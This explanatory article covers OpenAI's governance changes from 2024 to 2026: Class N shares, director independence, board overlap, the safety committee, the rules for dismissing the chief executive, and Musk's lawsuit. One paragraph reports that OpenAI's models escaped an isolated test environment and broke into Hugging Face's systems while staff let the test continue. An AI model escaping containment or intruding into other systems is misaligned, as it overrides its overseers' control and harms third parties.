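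## 2024 to 2026: the rules that replaced the general partner

The nonprofit continued to control the business through OpenAI GP for almost two years after Altman's return. OpenAI replaced that arrangement in October 2025, after first proposing to end nonprofit control. The rules on conflicts of interest changed much earlier.

### The conflict policy of March 2024

Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, on the day OpenAI published the WilmerHale findings, as Fortune reported. The board also issued a new conflict-of-interest policy that day. The directors had not known under the old annual disclosures that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

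OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its policy, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which reviewed the company's governance that September. So outsiders can't tell whether the 2019 voting exclusion survived. Altman's part in the Reddit deal is one of the few clues to how the policy worked. OpenAI announced the deal two months after the board issued the policy. Either the policy let an executive negotiate a deal in which he had a personal interest, or the board made an exception for Altman.

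### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would have hired its own staff to pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), it would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI had avoided that position in 2019 by using a general partner.

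Musk complicated the plan in February 2025, when a group he led offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board refused. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit's board special voting rights, which could help it resist hostile bids and overrule other investors. OpenAI eventually adopted a similar arrangement, so takeover defense, as well as charity law, may have shaped the new form of control.

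OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had been reviewing the restructuring since October 2024. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), her office, the Delaware Department of Justice, attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

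The reversal left open how much control the nonprofit would have. Not For Private Gain warned that month that the new company's directors would not have to put the mission first unless its certificate of incorporation required it. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) noted that a future nonprofit board could in theory dismiss the leadership again, but called this extremely unlikely because Altman now had a much tighter hold on the board.

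### Class N shares

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Ordinary stock, with no cap on returns, replaced the capped interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 percent, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

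The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N common stock, a separate class of shares that only the Foundation holds. Its 26 percent stake would not normally be enough for control. As long as it keeps the Class N shares, its board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and can also remove them, under California Attorney General Bonta's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the nonprofit.

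Class N shares protect the Foundation's control from dilution much as the general partner did, because new investors do not reduce the Foundation's power to choose directors. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy 2026) points out that the Foundation could even sell its entire 26 percent stake and still control the board. Bracy and her co-author, Orson Aguilar, both critics of the restructuring, consider this a risk that investors should know about before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

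But the Foundation's control is less direct than the nonprofit's was. OpenAI GP managed the business and could instruct its officers. The Foundation chooses the directors who supervise the officers, and if it dislikes an ordinary business decision, its main remedy is to replace those directors.

In 2019, the nonprofit's directors without stakes would have decided the dispute over whether to pay investors $100 million of the $300 million in spare cash. Today OpenAI Group's board would decide it, and its directors may consider shareholders' wishes, as in any public benefit corporation. The Foundation would also receive $26 million of the payout. Under the old structure, the nonprofit's main financial claim was to profits above the investors' caps, so it gained much less from an early distribution.

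OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change the stated mission, sell the company or a material part of its assets, amend the corporate governance guidelines, or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to issue most new stock that carries a vote on directors, and to make amendments that would single out the Class N holder for harm. These veto rights do not cover budgets, dividends or executive pay.

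Investors gained a vote on removing directors, which they did not automatically have in the partnership. Not For Private Gain, citing OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, reports that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors. But shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

For now, the other shareholders' power to remove directors poses little threat to the Foundation's control. They own 74 percent of the shares. If every ordinary share has one vote, they would need 66.7 percent of all votes to remove a director over the Foundation's opposition. That would take about nine in ten of their shares, so Microsoft could block a removal by abstaining. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake to 15 percent, the others would need the support of only 78 percent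 of their shares.

The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares. It must notify California's attorney general in writing at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or to a material reduction in the shares' rights. The memorandum does not require his consent, so he would have to go to court to stop either.

### Directors' independence and their stakes

The memorandum requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager, or have any relationship or interest that, "in the determination of the PBC Board", could compromise their judgment.

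The new definition of independence is better than OpenAI's earlier one. Altman counted as independent under the 2019 rules because he owned no units, but as chief executive he cannot be independent now. The new test can also cover a director's interest in a supplier or customer, which the old rules did not cover.

The independence requirement is also much easier to interpret loosely, because OpenAI Group's board decides whether its own members are independent instead of checking a list of partners. The memorandum does not limit how many of them may own shares. The requirement applies to OpenAI Group's directors rather than the nonprofit's, whom the 2019 limit covered. The memorandum sets no independence requirement for the Foundation's directors as such.

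David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, are an early test of the new rules. OpenAI lists them as independent, but both run companies that are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website, according to Not For Private Gain. In 2023, Brockman cited D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director as a reason to remove him.

The memorandum promises "robust" conflict-of-interest policies and three committees made up only of independent directors, for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. It doesn't bar directors with a stake from any vote, but on safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

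A breach of the new rule is harder to detect than a breach of the 2019 exclusion, which would have appeared in the minutes. An outsider would now have to know why a director voted as they did. The new rule's advantage is that it binds every director, including those biased by ambition or friendship.

The new duty is also limited to safety and security. It would not normally cover payouts, the main target of the 2019 exclusion, or Altman's dealings with Helion and Reddit. Bracy notes that OpenAI Group's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security decisions". Not For Private Gain criticizes the duty for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests might also conflict with the mission.

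### One group of people, two boards

When OpenAI completed the restructuring, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The two attorneys general required a second Foundation-only director within a year.

OpenAI met that deadline in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, one of the four AI safety researchers the old board had considered in 2023. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano had joined the safety committee and become a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. By November the Foundation had eleven directors: Taylor, who chairs the board, Altman, D'Angelo, Christiano, Kolter, Vélez, Vince, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. If all of them except Christiano and Kolter sit on both boards, OpenAI Group has nine voting directors.

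The overlap weakens the power to replace directors, because most of the people who hold that power are also directors it could be used to replace. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, considers the settlement stronger than the earlier proposals. But she said of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

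OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because the outside directors of 2023 knew too little about the business they supervised, and a Foundation board with no seats at OpenAI Group could easily know even less. The attorneys general also required annual training for directors who serve on both boards, although OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer provides part of it.

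Anthropic, a competitor, separates the roles more clearly. Stokel-Walker describes a trust that can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors and is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI's Foundation has more formal power because it can appoint all of OpenAI Group's directors, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors apparently also sit on the OpenAI Group board, which they are supposed to supervise.

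### The safety committee

The Foundation's most direct remaining power is over safety. Its Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

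Kolter can attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives whatever information its directors receive. This is an improvement on 2022, when management did not tell OpenAI's directors about ChatGPT in advance. But his right to information does not cover anything management withholds from OpenAI Group's board. Under OpenAI's safety procedures, an internal group assesses each model, and Altman or someone he designates then decides whether it is safe enough to release.

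The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony at the 2026 trial is some evidence against this. He said his committee had twice formally requested delays to models, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. But he was describing his own committee, and OpenAI has not said which models were delayed or why.

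In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that it did not need to be stopped. It is unknown whether anyone told the safety committee before the attack. The committee has authority over how OpenAI develops and releases models, so if it knew, it could have intervened.

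The committee has no known staff of its own, and its members are part-time directors. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If he divides the work that way, the committee may struggle to get the staff it needs.

### Dismissing the chief executive

OpenAI Group's bylaws reportedly require two-thirds of its non-employee directors to agree before the board can fire the chief executive. The source is Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a short item on an e-commerce news site. The item summarizes an analysis by Schizer, Musk's expert witness, so the rule's exact wording is uncertain.

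The table shows how such a rule would work if exactly two-thirds is enough and every eligible director votes. The first row applies it to the board that dismissed Altman.

| Board | Non-employee directors | Votes needed to dismiss | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI Group, May 2026 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| OpenAI Group, November 2026 | 8 | 6 | 3 |

The rule would have made Altman easier to dismiss in 2023, because any two of D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have done it without Sutskever. It protects him now because the board is larger. Dismissing him takes six votes from the eight outsiders, so he needs only three supporters among them to stay. A simple majority would require five votes.

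Shopifreaks reports that Altman needed only two supporters in May 2026. Two would be enough if his own vote counted, or if the rule required more than two-thirds. If only the six non-employees vote and four votes are enough to remove him, he would need three.

The Foundation could probably get around the two-thirds rule, because the rule applies to a vote of OpenAI Group's board, not the Foundation's, and OpenAI states that the Foundation can replace OpenAI Group's directors "at any time". If five of the eight outsiders on OpenAI Group's board wanted to dismiss Altman and three refused, the five would be one vote short. All eight also sit on the Foundation's board, along with Altman, Kolter and Christiano. If Kolter and Christiano sided with the five, the Foundation could vote seven to four to remove one of the three from OpenAI Group's board. The five would then make up more than two-thirds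 of the seven remaining outsiders and could dismiss Altman.

The same method could work even if the outsiders split four to four. The four on one side, together with Kolter and Christiano, would have six of the Foundation's eleven votes. They could remove two opponents from OpenAI Group's board, and those four would then be exactly two-thirds of the remaining six.

This route is an inference from the Foundation's published powers. It assumes that the Foundation still decides by a simple majority and that no unpublished bylaw blocks the route. If it works, the two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board could cast the deciding votes on whether Altman keeps his job. The directors would still have to persuade employees and Microsoft to accept the result, which their predecessors could not do.

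### Enforcement by the attorneys general

The new rules are easier to enforce than those of 2019, at least for the attorneys general. Under California's memorandum, disputes go to a state court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement alone. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior managers of OpenAI Group must be available to meet it every quarter. If the Foundation gives notice of a major change, the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense.

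Jennings secured similar commitments for Delaware, where the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. Her office notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. OpenAI must give her office advance notice of significant changes in governance.

Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information. His office has since confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, according to Bracy, though the subject of the investigation is not public. The nonprofit employed few people, and a deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, the operating business, signed the memorandum on its behalf.

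| | Rules announced in 2019 | Rules since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the nonprofit's control | Ownership of OpenAI GP, which managed the business | Class N shares, which appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors |
| Limit on directors' stakes | Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold them | No known numerical limit; most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent |
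| Voting on conflicts | Directors with stakes could not vote | Unpublished policy; only the mission counts on safety and security |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | A majority of the nonprofit's directors | Reportedly two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors, whom the Foundation can replace |
| Who can enforce the rules | Attorneys general, under charity law; perhaps investors, under their contracts | Attorneys general, under charity law and the 2025 commitments |

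### Schizer's testimony and the 2026 verdict

Musk's lawsuit could have produced a court ruling on OpenAI's governance. According to AI Law Wiki, he had narrowed his 26 claims to two, breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, by the time the trial began on 27 April 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the case with an advisory jury, whose verdict she could reject.

In a March 2026 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) let OpenAI's witnesses tell the jury that the company had negotiated with the attorneys general, but barred them from revealing the outcome. OpenAI therefore could not present the absence of an objection as official approval.

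Schizer, who had run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees, testified about how such organizations normally work. He said that the board oversees the officers, that one of its most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, and that it may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. According to The Mendocino Voice, Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He also thought it unacceptable for a chief executive to give the board incomplete or unreliable information. If the assumptions are true, his opinion supports the directors' reasons for acting in 2023, but it does not address WilmerHale's criticism that they acted too quickly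 and without hearing Altman.

Schizer argued that in the 2025 recapitalization, as in the 2023 Microsoft deal, the nonprofit had not properly evaluated what it received. The attorneys general had also looked at the price. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the transaction, and California relied in its memorandum on OpenAI's representation that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Their decision not to object is some evidence against Schizer's view, but it does not prove that the nonprofit got the best available deal.

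OpenAI's lawyer, Randall Jackson, also attacked Schizer's expertise because Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to judge what a nonprofit board should do. That is true of the board's procedures, which a governance specialist can assess.

In May 2026 the judge dismissed the claims because Musk had sued too late, so the case did not resolve whether the directors had governed the charity properly. Musk had also wanted the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board and both Altman and Brockman as officers of the business, but the judge did not have to decide whether their conduct justified removal.
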